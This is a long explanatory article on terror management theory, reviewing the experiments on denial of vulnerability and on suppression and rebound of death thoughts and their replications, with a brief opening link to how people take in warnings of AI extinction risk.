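# Terror management theory and the denial of vulnerability: the claim, the replications, and estimates of extinction risk from AI

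## What does terror management theory claim?

Terror management theory is a theory in social psychology about how people cope with knowing they will die. Its central claim is that people would live in fear because they want to stay alive and know they can't do so forever, but that their culture and self-esteem hold back much of this fear. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed the theory in 1986. Psychologists have since run hundreds of experiments on it, most of which remind people of their own death and then measure how they judge others.

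In a less famous part of the theory, the three psychologists argue that when people are thinking about death, they push the thought away or persuade themselves that they are not at risk. If the psychologists are right, this could affect how people respond to warnings that AI may end humanity, since anyone who takes in such a warning is thinking about death, including their own.

### From Becker to the 1986 theory

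The idea came from Ernest Becker, a cultural anthropologist whose book *The Denial of Death* won a Pulitzer Prize in 1974. Academics mostly dismissed his work as untestable or speculation built on psychoanalysis. In *Tales from the Crypt*, Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski (1998) recall coming across his books in 1980, when they wanted to know why people need self-esteem and get on so badly with those unlike themselves. They thought they could test his ideas. Their founding chapter, *The Causes and Consequences of a Need for Self-Esteem*, presents the theory as an explanation of that need.

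Becker's argument, as Solomon and colleagues retell it, starts from the evolutionary idea that every living thing has some disposition to keep itself alive. Humans are also intelligent enough to picture the future. This ability helped them spread over the planet, but it also lets them understand that they will die, and that they could die at any moment from causes they can neither foresee nor control. This knowledge, combined with a strong desire to live, creates the potential for overwhelming terror.

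According to the theory, cultures developed partly to contain the terror of death. A cultural worldview is a set of shared beliefs about where people come from, what they should do and what happens when they die. It also offers literal immortality, through heaven or reincarnation, and symbolic immortality, the sense that something one belongs to or has made, such as a family, a nation or a body of work, will outlast one's death. Either kind is open only to people who live up to their culture's standards, which might mean growing large pumpkins or winning an Olympic medal. Self-esteem is the belief that one does live up to them. Solomon and colleagues trace its calming effect to childhood, when parents make their affection depend more and more on good behavior and children come to associate being good with being safe. Once children grasp that their parents will die too, they look to the culture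 for approval instead.

Nobody can prove a worldview, so people's faith in one depends largely on others sharing it. Someone who believes something else, or who breaks the rules, weakens the protection it gives. The theory's best-known prediction, worldview defense, is therefore that people reminded of death will rate those who praise their culture more favorably and its critics less favorably.

Hart (2019), in *What's Death Got to Do With It?*, sets out three hypotheses that make the theory testable. The mortality salience hypothesis is that people work harder to protect their worldview and self-esteem after an experimental reminder of their own death, which the field calls "mortality salience". The anxiety-buffer hypothesis is that people feel less anxiety under threat if an experimenter has just raised their self-esteem. The death-thought accessibility hypothesis is that an attack on someone's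 worldview or self-esteem makes thoughts of death come to mind more easily. Researchers usually measure this by asking people to complete word fragments such as COFF__, which can become COFFEE or COFFIN.

The theory claims that people would feel terrified if their defenses failed, not that they usually feel terrified. This makes it hard to test by asking people how they feel, because a calm person fits the theory as well as a frightened one. The experiments therefore look for changes in judgment and behavior.

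### What follows a reminder of death

The 1986 theory did not explain what people do while they are thinking about death. Pyszczynski, Greenberg and Solomon proposed an answer in *A dual-process model of defense against conscious and unconscious death-related thoughts* (1999), which describes two kinds of defense that occur one after the other.

Proximal defenses are direct responses to conscious thoughts of death. Someone who reads about a fatal accident and thinks, "that could have been me," may suppress the thought, deny being at risk, or act to reduce the risk. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* gives the examples of one person turning off a news report about the death toll and another reasoning that they aren't in a high-risk group. Pyszczynski, Lockett and colleagues (2021) write in *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* that such responses "make sense" in that each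 implies that death is not a problem until many years from now. These defenses don't address the fact that death will come eventually.

A few minutes after a reminder of death, the person is thinking about something else, but according to the model, the thought of death remains highly accessible at the edge of attention. Under the suppression-and-rebound hypothesis, people suppress thoughts of death right after the reminder, and these thoughts become more accessible after a delay. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, describe the usual explanation for the delay as being that suppression takes mental effort and people run out of the resources for it after two to six minutes.

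Distal defenses begin once death has left conscious attention. They are indirect responses to death, in which people defend their culture or their self-esteem. Disliking a critic of one's country, for example, has no logical bearing on how long one will live, but Pyszczynski and colleagues hold that it helps by restoring the sense of being a valuable person in a meaningful world. They report that distal defenses make death thoughts less accessible again. They also cite a test of the sequence. When an experimenter flashes a death-related word too briefly for people to notice it, the thought never becomes conscious, so proximal defenses have nothing to remove and distal defenses appear at once.

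### A standard experiment

In the usual experiment, the researcher randomly assigns people to write about their own death or about something else. The death group answers two questions: what emotions the thought of their own death arouses in them, and what they think will happen to them as they physically die. The control group answers the same questions about another topic, which may be neutral, such as watching television. Many researchers prefer an unpleasant topic, such as dental pain or an upcoming exam, because bad mood is then less likely to explain any difference between the groups. Next, participants do a distractor task, such as filling in a mood questionnaire or reading a dull passage, which gives thoughts of death time to leave conscious attention. The researcher then measures the outcome. In many studies, people read an essay criticizing the United States, supposedly written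 by an immigrant, and say how much they like its author.

The first published experiments measured a different outcome, the amount of bail set for a woman accused of prostitution. Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues (1989), in *Evidence For Terror Management Theory*, reasoned that a prostitute breaks a moral rule, that breaking the rule threatens the worldview behind it, and that a reminder of death should therefore make people harsher toward her. They first gave packets of forms to 24 municipal court judges in a large southwestern city, and 22 returned them. Half the packets contained the two questions about death. All of them contained a mood checklist, followed by a case brief like those the judges saw at work and a form for setting bail.

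Judges who had written about death set bail at $455 on average. The others set it at $50.

This first experiment was simpler than later ones. The control judges got no questionnaire in place of the death questions, so the two groups differed in how much they had written as well as in what they had written about. The mood checklist created an unplanned delay between the death questions and the case, and the idea that a delay matters came later. The checklist showed that the two groups were in much the same mood, which counts against the suspicion that the death questions had simply put the judges in a bad temper.

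Five experiments with students followed. The table gives average bail in all six.

| Experiment | Participants | Control group | Bail after death reminder | Bail in control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 judges | no questionnaire | $455 | $50 |
| 2 | 78 students (51 in the main analysis) | no questionnaire | $283 | $132 |
| 3 | 32 students | no questionnaire | $438 | $134 |
| 4 | 83 students | no questionnaire | $538 | $102 |
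| 5 | 36 students | wrote about eating, or no questionnaire | $474 | $220 (eating), $290 (none) |
| 6 | 34 students | anxiety questionnaire | $400 | $100 |

Each experiment also tried to rule out another explanation. In Experiment 2, the reminder raised bail only among students who disapproved of prostitution, from $78 to $414. Students' ratings of the experimenter didn't change, so the reminder had not made them more negative toward everyone. Experiment 3 added a woman who had helped the police catch a mugger, and the reminder raised the reward students recommended for her from $1,112 to $3,476. In Experiment 4, some students sat in front of a mirror, and self-awareness alone did not have the same effect as the reminder. Experiment 5 measured pulse and skin resistance and found no sign that the death questions had physically aroused anyone. Experiment 6 replaced the two questions with a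 scale measuring fear of death.

In Experiment 4, the reminder of death also raised bail among students with favorable views of prostitution, from $98 to $454, even though the theory implies that a prostitute threatens their worldview much less, if at all.

### How big the effect is, and how sure

To compare studies that measure different things, psychologists use an effect size, written *d* or *g*. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Treger and colleagues repeated the bail measure with 203 people recruited online. Those who wrote about death set bail at $383, and those who wrote on other topics set it at $328. Dividing the $55 difference by a standard deviation of about $290 gives an effect size of 0.19. The margin of error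 ran from −0.12 to 0.50, so the true effect could be small or zero. In a second study with 103 people, the opposite happened, and those who answered the death questions set lower bail ($244 against $321).

Rosenblatt and colleagues did not report effect sizes, but their test statistics allow an estimate. If the judges split evenly into two groups of eleven, the effect was about 0.9 standard deviations, with a margin of error from barely above zero to about 1.8. The same method gives roughly 2.4 for Experiment 4, which is larger than the gap in average height between men and women. It would be surprising if two written questions changed people's sense of justice that much. Small samples can produce very large or very small differences by chance, and journals have tended to publish the large ones.

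Registered replications are the main remedy. They repeat an earlier study with methods and analysis that researchers fix and reviewers check before data collection, so nobody can decide after seeing the results which participants to leave out or which outcome to report. Treger and colleagues did not register their studies in advance, but Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered replication report study 3 from Trafimow and Hughes 2012*, did so for an experiment on death-thought accessibility.

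### Is it death in particular?

Even researchers who accept the effects disagree about their cause. Hart reports that most critics accept that people want a meaningful world and a good opinion of themselves, but doubt that death is the underlying reason. Some studies have found that making people feel uncertain produces the same defensiveness as reminding them of death. Rival theories attribute the effects to uncertainty, lost meaning, lost control or the fear of exclusion rather than death.

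Hart also finds an inconsistency in the theory. Thinking about failing an exam threatens self-esteem. According to the death-thought accessibility hypothesis, a threat to self-esteem brings death closer to mind, and according to the mortality salience hypothesis, that should trigger defenses. Thinking about an exam should therefore have much the same effects as a reminder of death. Yet supporters long cited the lack of such effects from thinking about exams or dental pain as evidence for the theory. Hart's objection seems logically sound to me, although a supporter could reply that the exam question is just a weaker reminder of death.

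### Four claims to keep apart

Terror management theory makes at least four claims about what people do after a reminder of death, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Worldview defense has had the most attention and the most trouble with replication. Many Labs 4 repeated a classic 1994 experiment in many laboratories and could not reproduce the effect, according to FORRT's *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Worldview defense is a distal defense, so a failure to find it doesn't settle what people do while they are still thinking about death.

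If people suppress thoughts of death after a reminder, they should complete few word fragments with death words right afterward and more a few minutes later. The theory's account of worldview defense depends on these thoughts lingering, because distal defenses respond to them.

People may also respond to the thought of death by looking after themselves. Jamie Goldenberg and Jamie Arndt built this into the terror management health model, a 2008 extension of the theory to health decisions, which predicts different responses to conscious and nonconscious thoughts of death. Conscious thoughts should lead people either to protect their health or to deny and avoid the threat. Nonconscious ones should lead them to whatever supports their self-esteem, healthy or not. A model that allows both action and denial has to specify when to expect each, and one candidate is response efficacy, the belief that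 a recommended action would actually reduce the threat. Pyszczynski and colleagues themselves suggest that taking precautions may have been the most common proximal response to COVID-19, citing surveys in which 92 percent of people followed the guidelines at least to some extent. (The surveys don't tell us how many did so because they were thinking about death.)

Denial of vulnerability is a proximal defense in which people bend their beliefs so that their own death seems unlikely or far off. *Proximal and Distal Defense*, a short summary of the dual-process model, describes people "distorting their beliefs to logically imply that they have many remaining years to live." Denial is hard to detect because a low estimate of one's own risk may be accurate. A healthy 20-year-old who expects to live another sixty years, for example, is probably correct. The experimenter has to show that a reminder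 of death changed the estimate, on a question that leaves people room to deceive themselves. One such question is what sort of person they are. In-Mind's *Dealing with Death in Later Life* describes people disowning traits linked to an early death and claiming those linked to a long life. In the best-known experiments of this kind, the trait was how emotional they were.

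## What did the experiments on denial of vulnerability find?

In experiments that Jeff Greenberg and his colleagues published in 1993 and 2000, students tended to claim whichever level of emotionality they believed went with a long life, but they did so even without a reminder of death. In 2010, several of the same psychologists asked older people directly how long they expected to live. A reminder of death lengthened some estimates and shortened others.

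### A health test that people can cheat on

Solomon and colleagues introduce their work on denial with an experiment on self-deception from Quattrone and Tversky's *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), which is two years older than terror management theory. In the experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water, exercised, then put the arm back in. According to the Stanford University News Service, the students thought the experiment was about how rapid changes in temperature affect heart rate after exercise. After the first dip, the experimenters told some students that people who tolerate cold well live longer, and told the others the opposite. On the second dip, students who thought cold tolerance was a good sign kept their arms in the water much longer.

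Keeping an arm in cold water can't lengthen anyone's life. A person's tolerance is at best a sign of something already true about their body, and a student who deliberately holds on longer makes that sign unreliable. Holding on can reassure only people who don't notice that they are doing it on purpose, and Tversky told the news service that the students had deceived themselves into believing that they hadn't tried to influence the result.

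The experiment has two advantages over later work. It measured how long students could keep an arm in cold water, so the outcome doesn't depend on what they said about themselves. Each student was also timed before exercising, which gave a baseline from before they heard anything about life expectancy.

### How the emotionality design works

Greenberg and his colleagues replaced the cold water with a question about personality. The experimenter tells half the participants that emotional people tend to die young, and tells the other half that emotional people tend to live longer than average. Everyone then rates how emotional they are. Because the experimenter assigns people at random, the two halves should be about equally emotional, and any sizable gap between their ratings must come from what they heard. The measure of denial is therefore a subtraction:

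bias = (average rating of those who heard that emotional people live long) − (average rating of those who heard that emotional people die young)

Suppose people who heard the good news about emotionality average 6 on a nine-point scale and people who heard the bad news average 5. The bias is then one point.

Comparing the two groups gets around the problem that a low estimate of one's own risk may be accurate. Any one person who says "I'm not very emotional" may be right, but two groups of the same sort of people can't differ by a point and both be right on average. The comparison doesn't show which group's answers shifted, though. The people who heard that emotional people die young may have played down their feelings, or the others may have exaggerated theirs. Finding out would take a third group that heard nothing about lifespan.

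The psychologists also don't ask participants how long they expect to live. They infer that people who call themselves unemotional, after hearing that emotional people die young, do so to feel further from death. That is plausible, but there is a simpler explanation. Telling people that a trait goes with a long life makes it a better trait to have, and people like to think well of themselves even in matters unrelated to dying.

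Experiments on self-deception about intelligence and skin quality, which offer little protection against death, suggest that this simpler explanation deserves some weight. In a task that Sloman (2010) describes in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, people tracked dots on a screen as fast as they could, after hearing that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. Under some conditions, they deceived themselves about their performance to support the flattering conclusion. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed how much pain they tolerated when told that tolerance was a sign of how good their skin would be in future.

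A bias in emotionality ratings therefore supports terror management theory only if it is larger after a reminder of death than after a control topic.

### Do people believe their own answers?

The word "denial" suggests that people come to think they are safer than they did before, but their ratings can shift in the same way without this happening. Some participants may want to look healthy to the experimenter, or may guess the experiment's purpose and play along. Others may search their memories for times when they kept calm, find plenty, and sincerely conclude that they are calm people.

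The experiment on pain and skin is some evidence that self-deception happens. The women's behavior changed in the direction that gave them good news, while their ratings of their own effort went in the opposite direction. The proposed explanation is that people partly believe they freely chose to hold on and partly believe that something outside their control determined how long they lasted. Because they are unsure how much each contributed, they can shift their belief toward whichever account suits them. This lets them produce the evidence and then treat it as something they merely observed. On this view, they partly believe the biased answer.

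Sloman found that people deceived themselves about the dot task only when the feedback on their speed was vague, not when it gave precise values. "How emotional are you?" is a very vague question, so the emotionality design gives self-deception a very good chance of showing up. Sloman's result is also a reason to expect less denial when people must give answers that they or others could check. An experimenter could learn more by paying people for ratings that match those of a close friend, or by asking again a week later, when they have less reason to keep up an act.

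### Praise, and the exception to it

The 1993 experiments were meant to test self-esteem as much as denial. In an earlier experiment, Greenberg and his colleagues had given each student one of two standard texts, presented as a personal assessment. The neutral text said that students could generally compensate for their weaknesses, and the positive one said "your personality is fundamentally strong." Some students then watched seven minutes of a documentary that included an autopsy and an electrocution. Those who had received the neutral text reported more anxiety than students who watched a harmless clip, while those who had received the positive text did not. If self-esteem calms people, and people deny their vulnerability to stay calm, then praise should reduce the denial.

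Greenberg, Pyszczynski and colleagues (1993), in *Effects of self-esteem on vulnerability-denying defensive distortions*, tested this in two studies. In Study 1, they gave participants positive or neutral feedback on their personalities, told them either that emotional people die young or that they live long, and asked how emotional they were. Participants given neutral feedback biased their answers, calling themselves more emotional if told that emotional people live long and less emotional if told that they die young. Positive feedback removed this bias, except among participants whom the experimenters had reminded of death.

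The exception is awkward for the claim that self-esteem protects people from the fear of death, because the protection failed after a reminder of death, when people should need it most. It also doesn't fit easily with a later experiment that Solomon and colleagues describe. After a reminder of death, students who had just received neutral feedback defended their country against a critic, while students who had just received praise did not. Praise seems to prevent worldview defense after a reminder but not denial of vulnerability. When Solomon and colleagues retell Study 1 in 1998, they report that praise reduced the need for denial and leave out the exception.

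The model in *A dual-process model of defense against conscious and unconscious death-related thoughts* could explain this exception. It holds that self-esteem comes into play only once people have stopped consciously thinking about death. Feeling good about oneself doesn't answer the thought "I could die soon," so people who are still having that thought might well look for a direct answer to it. But Pyszczynski, Greenberg and Solomon published the model six years after the 1993 paper. The exception may have helped them think of the model, and if so, it can't also be a test of it.

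Study 1 gives mixed evidence on whether conscious thoughts of death cause denial. Among people who were praised, only those reminded of death showed the bias, as one would expect if such thoughts contribute to it. But people given neutral feedback were biased without any reminder. One could reply that hearing "emotional people die young" is itself a reminder of death. If so, the study compared a strong reminder with a weak one, and it becomes hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

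Study 2 replaced the praise with a self-esteem questionnaire, which participants filled in before hearing about emotionality and lifespan. Participants with low self-esteem biased their answers toward a long life, and those with high self-esteem didn't. Solomon and colleagues took this to mean that lasting self-esteem protects people as a temporary boost does. But the experimenters couldn't assign people to have low self-esteem, and people who have it differ from others in many ways. For instance, they may be less sure what they are like, and someone unsure how emotional they are will be easier to sway with any claim about emotional people.

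### Does denial come first?

In *Proximal and distal defenses in response to reminders of one's mortality* (2000), Greenberg, Arndt and colleagues tested the model's order of defenses and reported evidence for it. The table shows the predicted pattern, compared with people who thought about a control topic.

| Defense | Right after a reminder of death | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of vulnerability | stronger | no stronger |
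| Worldview defense | no stronger | stronger |

Darrell's *Die at the Right Time* (2018), a master's thesis on how long the delay should be, describes an experiment in which participants who believed that emotional people die sooner tried to appear less emotional when death was in focal attention. Of all the experiments on denial, this one is the closest to the theory's claim about conscious thoughts of death. *Can death be good for your health?*, an introduction to the terror management health model from ISSEP, a society for existential psychology, cites only this paper for the claim that people respond to conscious thoughts of death with denial.

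That is a lot to rest on one paper, because a pattern like the one in the table is hard to establish. The bias in emotionality ratings is a difference between two groups. The effect of a reminder on that bias is a difference between two such differences, which takes four groups. Testing whether the effect fades with a delay means comparing two such effects, which takes eight groups. Each step makes the answer less certain, because the same number of people is split among more groups and each subtraction adds noise.

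With 100 participants in equal groups, the margin of error is about 0.4 standard deviations for the simple bias, 0.8 for the effect of a reminder on the bias, and 1.6 for the change in that effect over time. Researchers can reduce these margins by recruiting more people or using fewer groups, for example by telling everyone that emotional people die young. But an experiment of ordinary size can detect a change in the reminder's effect over time only if the change is very large, so a small experiment that finds no denial after a delay is weak evidence that there is none.

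### Asking older people how long they will live

The emotionality question is an indirect way to find out whether people think they will die soon. In *Mortality Salience Effects on the Life Expectancy Estimates of Older Adults*, Maxfield, Solomon, Pyszczynski and Greenberg (2010) simply asked, "To what age do you expect to live?" They described the belief that one has many years left as perhaps the most direct and simple form of proximal defense, and said that no terror management research had used life expectancy estimates as an outcome before.

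Maxfield and colleagues gave 160 packets of questionnaires to people attending a lecture series for older adults at a liberal arts college. The participants completed the packets at home, and 134 people, 108 of them women, returned them. They were between 57 and 87 years old, and 71 on average. The packets began with 23 yes-or-no questions measuring neuroticism, a general tendency to feel fear and anxiety. Then 73 people answered the two standard questions about their own death, and 61 answered matching questions about intense physical pain. The remaining questions covered mood (60 items), self-esteem (20 items), gender, age and, last, life expectancy. Subtracting each person's age from the age they expected to reach gave the number of years they thought they had left.

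Maxfield and colleagues expected anxious people to give longer estimates after a reminder of death, because anxious people handle fear less well and are more inclined to cope by avoidance. They didn't predict longer estimates across the whole sample, and people who had written about death gave slightly shorter ones than people who had written about pain. A difference at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in nine (p = .11).

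The reminder's effect depended on neuroticism, shifting 0.73 years toward a longer estimate with each extra point on the neuroticism scale (B = 0.73, t = 3.50). The size of this shift depended in turn on age (B = −0.08, t = −2.90). Maxfield and colleagues then divided the sample by age. Among the 60 people aged 73 to 87, neither the reminder nor neuroticism had a detectable effect. Among the 74 people aged 57 to 72, the reminder lengthened estimates by 7.9 years at high neuroticism (one standard deviation above the average, or about 13 out of 23) and shortened them by 5.8 years at low neuroticism (one standard deviation below, or about 3).

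The next table puts these changes in context for the younger group, using the slope of 0.94 years per point of neuroticism that Maxfield and colleagues found among people who wrote about pain. The figures are years above or below what a person of average neuroticism in the pain group expected.

| Neuroticism | Wrote about pain | Wrote about death | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +4.6 | −1.2 | −5.8 |
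| High | −4.6 | +3.3 | +7.9 |

Anxious people expected to live about nine years less than calm people after writing about pain, but about four and a half years more after writing about death. At average neuroticism, the two effects nearly cancel, leaving expected lifespan about one year longer.

Maxfield and colleagues interpreted the longer estimates as denial. But the anxious people who wrote about death still expected slightly fewer years than the calm people who wrote about pain (3.3 above the reference point, compared with 4.6). They may have replaced an unusually pessimistic estimate with an ordinary one. We can't tell whether the new estimates were distorted by being too long, because the experiment didn't measure the participants' health or likely lifespan.

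The shorter estimates among calm people are harder to explain, because the idea of denial doesn't imply that thinking about death should make a calm person expect to live almost six years less. Maxfield and colleagues suggest that calm people were striving for acceptance of death, or at least "sober realism," and that the oldest group didn't respond because it had come to accept death or because people of that age can't plausibly claim many more years. Each suggestion is reasonable by itself, but together they let the theory explain any result, since longer estimates count as denial, shorter ones as acceptance, and unchanged ones as either acceptance or denial by people who couldn't plausibly raise their estimates.

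The analysis also seems to have been partly exploratory. Maxfield and colleagues write that they had "no strong expectations" about how the age groups would respond, beyond a suspicion that the oldest would respond less, but later call the combined effect of age, neuroticism and the reminder "predicted." They divided the age groups at 72, while an earlier study that they cite divided them at 74. The two main estimates come from a line fitted to data from only 74 people. If neuroticism scores followed a bell curve, about a dozen people would lie beyond each of the two points at which the effects were estimated. The margins of error run from about 3.5 to 12.4 years for the lengthening and from about 1.8 to 9.8 for the shortening. Both ranges exclude zero, but they don't account for other ways of dividing the sample.

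### The wrong moment for denial

The order of the questionnaires is a problem for the claim that the longer estimates were a proximal defense. Before estimating their life expectancy, these people answered 80 items about their mood and self-esteem. At five seconds an item, this takes almost seven minutes, which is longer than people are supposed to keep suppressing thoughts of death.

Maxfield and colleagues included the two questionnaires partly as "a delay and distraction" that would make people less likely to connect the reminder with the question about life expectancy. According to the model, people should have moved on to distal defenses after this delay. Darrell reports that about 48 percent of the experiments in a 2010 meta-analysis used the same mood questionnaire, in its 20-item or 60-item form, to create the delay before measuring distal defenses.

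A defender of the theory could reply that the question "To what age do you expect to live?" brings death straight back to mind, so that denial starts again. This may well be true, but the question also brings death to mind for people who wrote about pain, so the two groups differ only in what they thought about several minutes earlier. The model makes no clear prediction for that case. Alternatively, the thoughts that lingered after the reminder may have made anxious people more ready to deny their vulnerability once the subject came up again. Researchers could test this by asking some people the question right after the reminder and others after a delay, as Greenberg, Arndt and colleagues did with emotionality.

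Other weaknesses seem less serious. People filled in the packets at home, so nobody could check that they did them in order and without a break. Thinking about pain might make older people think about illness and therefore death, but only six participants mentioned death when writing about pain, and leaving them out didn't significantly change the results. People who had written about death tended to report more negative feelings (p = .06), and people with more negative feelings gave shorter estimates. When Maxfield and colleagues adjusted for mood and self-esteem, the combined effect of age, neuroticism and the reminder of death remained, though the evidence for it was weaker (p = .02 instead of below .01).

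### No replications of denial

There seems to be no preregistered or independent replication of the emotionality experiments or the life expectancy study. Greenberg, Pyszczynski and Solomon co-wrote the 1993, 2000 and 2010 papers. This doesn't make the results wrong, but nobody without a stake in the theory seems to have checked them. The experiments on skin and intelligence lend some support to the idea that people distort evidence about themselves, but they didn't include a reminder of death, so they can't show that thinking about death makes people do it more.

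The large replication projects bear on denial only indirectly, since the Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* tested worldview defense and Rife et al. tested death-thought accessibility. The size of the original literature can't make up for the lack of replications. Pyszczynski, Greenberg and Solomon (2010), in *The Machine in the Ghost*, count over 170 studies in at least nine countries, but add that the effects occur mainly when thoughts of death are on the fringes of consciousness, whereas denial of vulnerability is supposed to happen when they are at the center.

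A replication would be easy to run, since it needs only a reminder of death, a sentence about emotional people and a rating, with no delay between them. But it would need more participants than such experiments have usually had. If a reminder of death increased the bias by 0.4 standard deviations, a respectable effect in this field, researchers would need about 800 participants in four equal groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

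## Do people push thoughts of death out of mind?

According to terror management theory, people protect themselves from thoughts of death partly by putting them aside. Early experiments suggested that this works for a few minutes, after which death comes to mind more easily than before. In the largest test of the idea, with about 3,400 students, death words instead came to mind most easily right after a reminder of death and less easily after a delay.

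### Why the theory needs suppression

Psychologists testing terror management theory often found that people defended their worldview a few minutes after a reminder of death but not immediately after it. Greenberg and his colleagues proposed the suppression-and-rebound hypothesis to explain this delay in 1994, in the paper whose worldview-defense result Many Labs 4 later tried to repeat. As Rife and colleagues summarize it in their *Registered Replication Report*, people want to avoid thinking about death, so they suppress the thought at first, and the reminder takes effect only after some time has passed.

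If this is right, people should produce few death words right after the reminder. But a low score could mean either that they are suppressing thoughts of death or that the writing made little impression on them. To tell which, an experimenter has to interfere with suppression and see whether people then produce more death words.

### Keeping people too busy to suppress

Arndt and colleagues (1997), in *Suppression, Accessibility of Death-Related Thoughts, and Cultural Worldview Defense*, used cognitive load to test whether people suppress thoughts of death. Cognitive load means giving people a second task that takes up their attention, such as holding a long number in memory. If suppression takes mental effort, people should be worse at it while doing the second task.

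In Study 1, people under low load showed the usual pattern of few death words at first and more after a delay, while people under high load showed the opposite. In Study 2, people under high load also defended their worldview sooner, becoming more pro-American immediately after the reminder of death, while the others did not. In Study 3, people who had a chance to defend their worldview showed less of the delayed rise in death words.

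These experiments are the best evidence for suppression. A memory task has nothing to do with death, so it isn't obvious why it would bring death words to mind sooner unless it stopped people from holding them back. Another possible explanation for the busy group's results is that people with little attention to spare write down the first completion that occurs to them, which could easily be a death word after several minutes of writing about death. This wouldn't explain why people with attention to spare produced more death words after a delay than before it.

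In 2007, Arndt and colleagues extended the idea to cancer. In one of their studies, thoughts of death came to mind less readily for people who felt more vulnerable to cancer. The researchers took this as a sign of suppression. It could be, but these people may also have got used to the idea, or may think of treatment rather than death.

The load experiments also share a weakness with the experiments on denial. Study 1 tests for a difference between differences, which takes many participants to detect. Rife and colleagues knew of no earlier preregistered replication of any finding on death-thought accessibility.

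### Longer delays and bigger effects

In 2015, Steinman and Updegraff combined earlier experiments on death-thought accessibility in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of studies. Delays of 7 to 20 minutes tended to produce larger increases in accessibility than delays of 2 to 6 minutes, as one would expect if people suppress the thought for a while and then stop.

But Steinman and Updegraff compared separate experiments, not participants assigned to different delays within the same experiment. Laboratories that favored long delays may also have used different distractor tasks, word lists or kinds of participants. A meta-analysis also can't include results that nobody published. If researchers expected an effect only after a delay, they would have been more likely to write up experiments that found one after a delay.

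### The reverse result

Trafimow and Hughes (2012), in *Testing the Death Thought Suppression and Rebound Hypothesis*, pointed out that the hypothesis had plenty of indirect support but few direct tests. In their third study, about 120 people wrote online about either their own death or dental pain. Half of each group then went straight to a word task, and the other half first read an article about hotels and answered questions on it. The task was to make five words from 19 jumbled letters, which allowed "death", "corpse" and "kill" as well as many words unrelated to death.

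People who had just written about death produced 0.94 death words on average, compared with 0.58 in the other three groups combined. The difference was 0.37 standard deviations, with a margin of error from about zero to 0.73, which is weak evidence by itself (p = .045). The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the delay. Two of the other three groups had written about teeth, so the people who did the task immediately after writing about death would have scored higher than the three groups combined even if writing about death had raised the number of death words equally at both times.

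The result was nevertheless awkward for the theory, and it was cheap to repeat.

### Twenty-two laboratories

Rife and colleagues repeated the study in 22 laboratories in 11 countries, including the United States, Slovakia, Turkey and the Republic of the Congo. They consulted Trafimow and Hughes and made every change the two recommended. They also added the more common fragment task, in which 6 of 25 word fragments could be completed as death-related words. SK__L, for example, can become SKULL or SKILL. Each student did one of the two tasks, either immediately or after reading about a renovated hotel and answering four questions.

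The laboratories collected data from 4,641 students and kept 3,415. The abstract gives 3,447, but the laboratory totals add up to 3,414. The next table shows the main results as differences in the average number of death words, with margins of error in brackets.

| Comparison | Five-word task | Fragment task |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about death: no delay minus delay | +0.11 (0.03 to 0.20) | +0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
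| Wrote about death minus wrote about dental pain, both timings | +0.06 (0.01 to 0.10) | +0.17 (0.06 to 0.29) |

Writing about death brought death words to mind, more strongly without a delay than after one. On the fragment task, the two differences together imply that students who had just written about death produced roughly 0.27 more death words than students who had written about dental pain. After the delay, the gap was only about 0.07. The hypothesis predicts the opposite, a small gap that grows after the delay.

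Both gaps are small. An extra 0.2 words means one more death word for every five students, when students who had written about dental pain already produced about 1.4 each. That difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, which an experiment with 20 or 30 people per group would usually miss. In *Do Pandemics Trigger Death Thoughts?* (2024), Leung, Chew and Caltabiano assigned 203 people to the standard death reminder, a severe pandemic, a mild pandemic or a dental control, and found no significant effect on the fragment task. With about 50 people per group, their margin of error was about 0.4 standard deviations, so they could have missed an effect of 0.2.

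### Checking the figures

The article by Rife and colleagues contains some errors. It gives the margin of error for the delay on the five-word task as −0.02 to −0.03, which is impossible because the estimate is −0.11. The table above uses −0.20, the presumed correct value, in place of −0.02. The article also attributes the extra 0.08 death words in the repeat of the original comparison to the other three groups. This is backwards, because its table of laboratory averages shows that students who had just written about death scored higher in 14 laboratories and lower in 5. The corrected direction agrees with Trafimow and Hughes.

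The variation between laboratories is a larger problem. Rife and colleagues report that nine laboratories each found significantly more death words without a delay on the fragment task, and that about 76 percent of the variation between laboratories goes beyond chance. Their table of averages doesn't seem to support either claim. A typical laboratory kept about 155 students and divided them among eight combinations of topic, timing and task, which leaves about 20 in each. If the groups were equal in size, only two of the 22 differences would be significant, and the laboratories would differ no more than expected by chance.

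On the same assumption, the pooled difference is 0.21 words, with a margin of error from about 0.09 to 0.34, so the main result still holds. Sixteen of the 22 laboratories found more death words without a delay, and none found strong evidence for the opposite.

The exclusions may matter more. Rife and colleagues dropped students who left questions blank or whose essays strayed from the topic, which is sensible if the students were careless. But students might also have done these things to avoid thinking about death, so the people most inclined to suppress the thought may be missing from the comparison.

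*Measuring American adults' perceptions about human existence* (2025) used the more traditional delay, a mood questionnaire that took three to five minutes, with two versions of the word task given before and after it. The number of death words rose over the delay with one version and fell with the other. In each case, it moved in the same direction for people reminded of death and for the control group. The choice of fragments apparently mattered more than the reminder did, which is a reason to distrust any small study that measures a rebound with different word lists at the two times.

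### Was the reminder too weak?

David Lishner and Christopher Groves found an error in an earlier version of Rife and colleagues' analysis code, and then commented on the corrected article in *Multilab Replications Provide Theoretical and Methodological Insight* (2025). They agree that the results count against suppression and rebound. Their main concern is how few death words the students produced.

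On the five-word task, 76 of the 329 students who had just written about death (23 percent) came up with at least one death word. The average was 0.38 death words, less than half of what Trafimow and Hughes had found. Most students therefore had the lowest possible score, which psychologists call a floor effect. The evidence from this task is also fragile, because the comparison that repeats the original study gives p = .028, but p = .054 after a standard correction for groups whose scores vary by different amounts. The fragment task worked better. On that task, 81 percent of students produced at least one death word, and the same comparison gives a difference of 0.25 standard deviations (p < .001).

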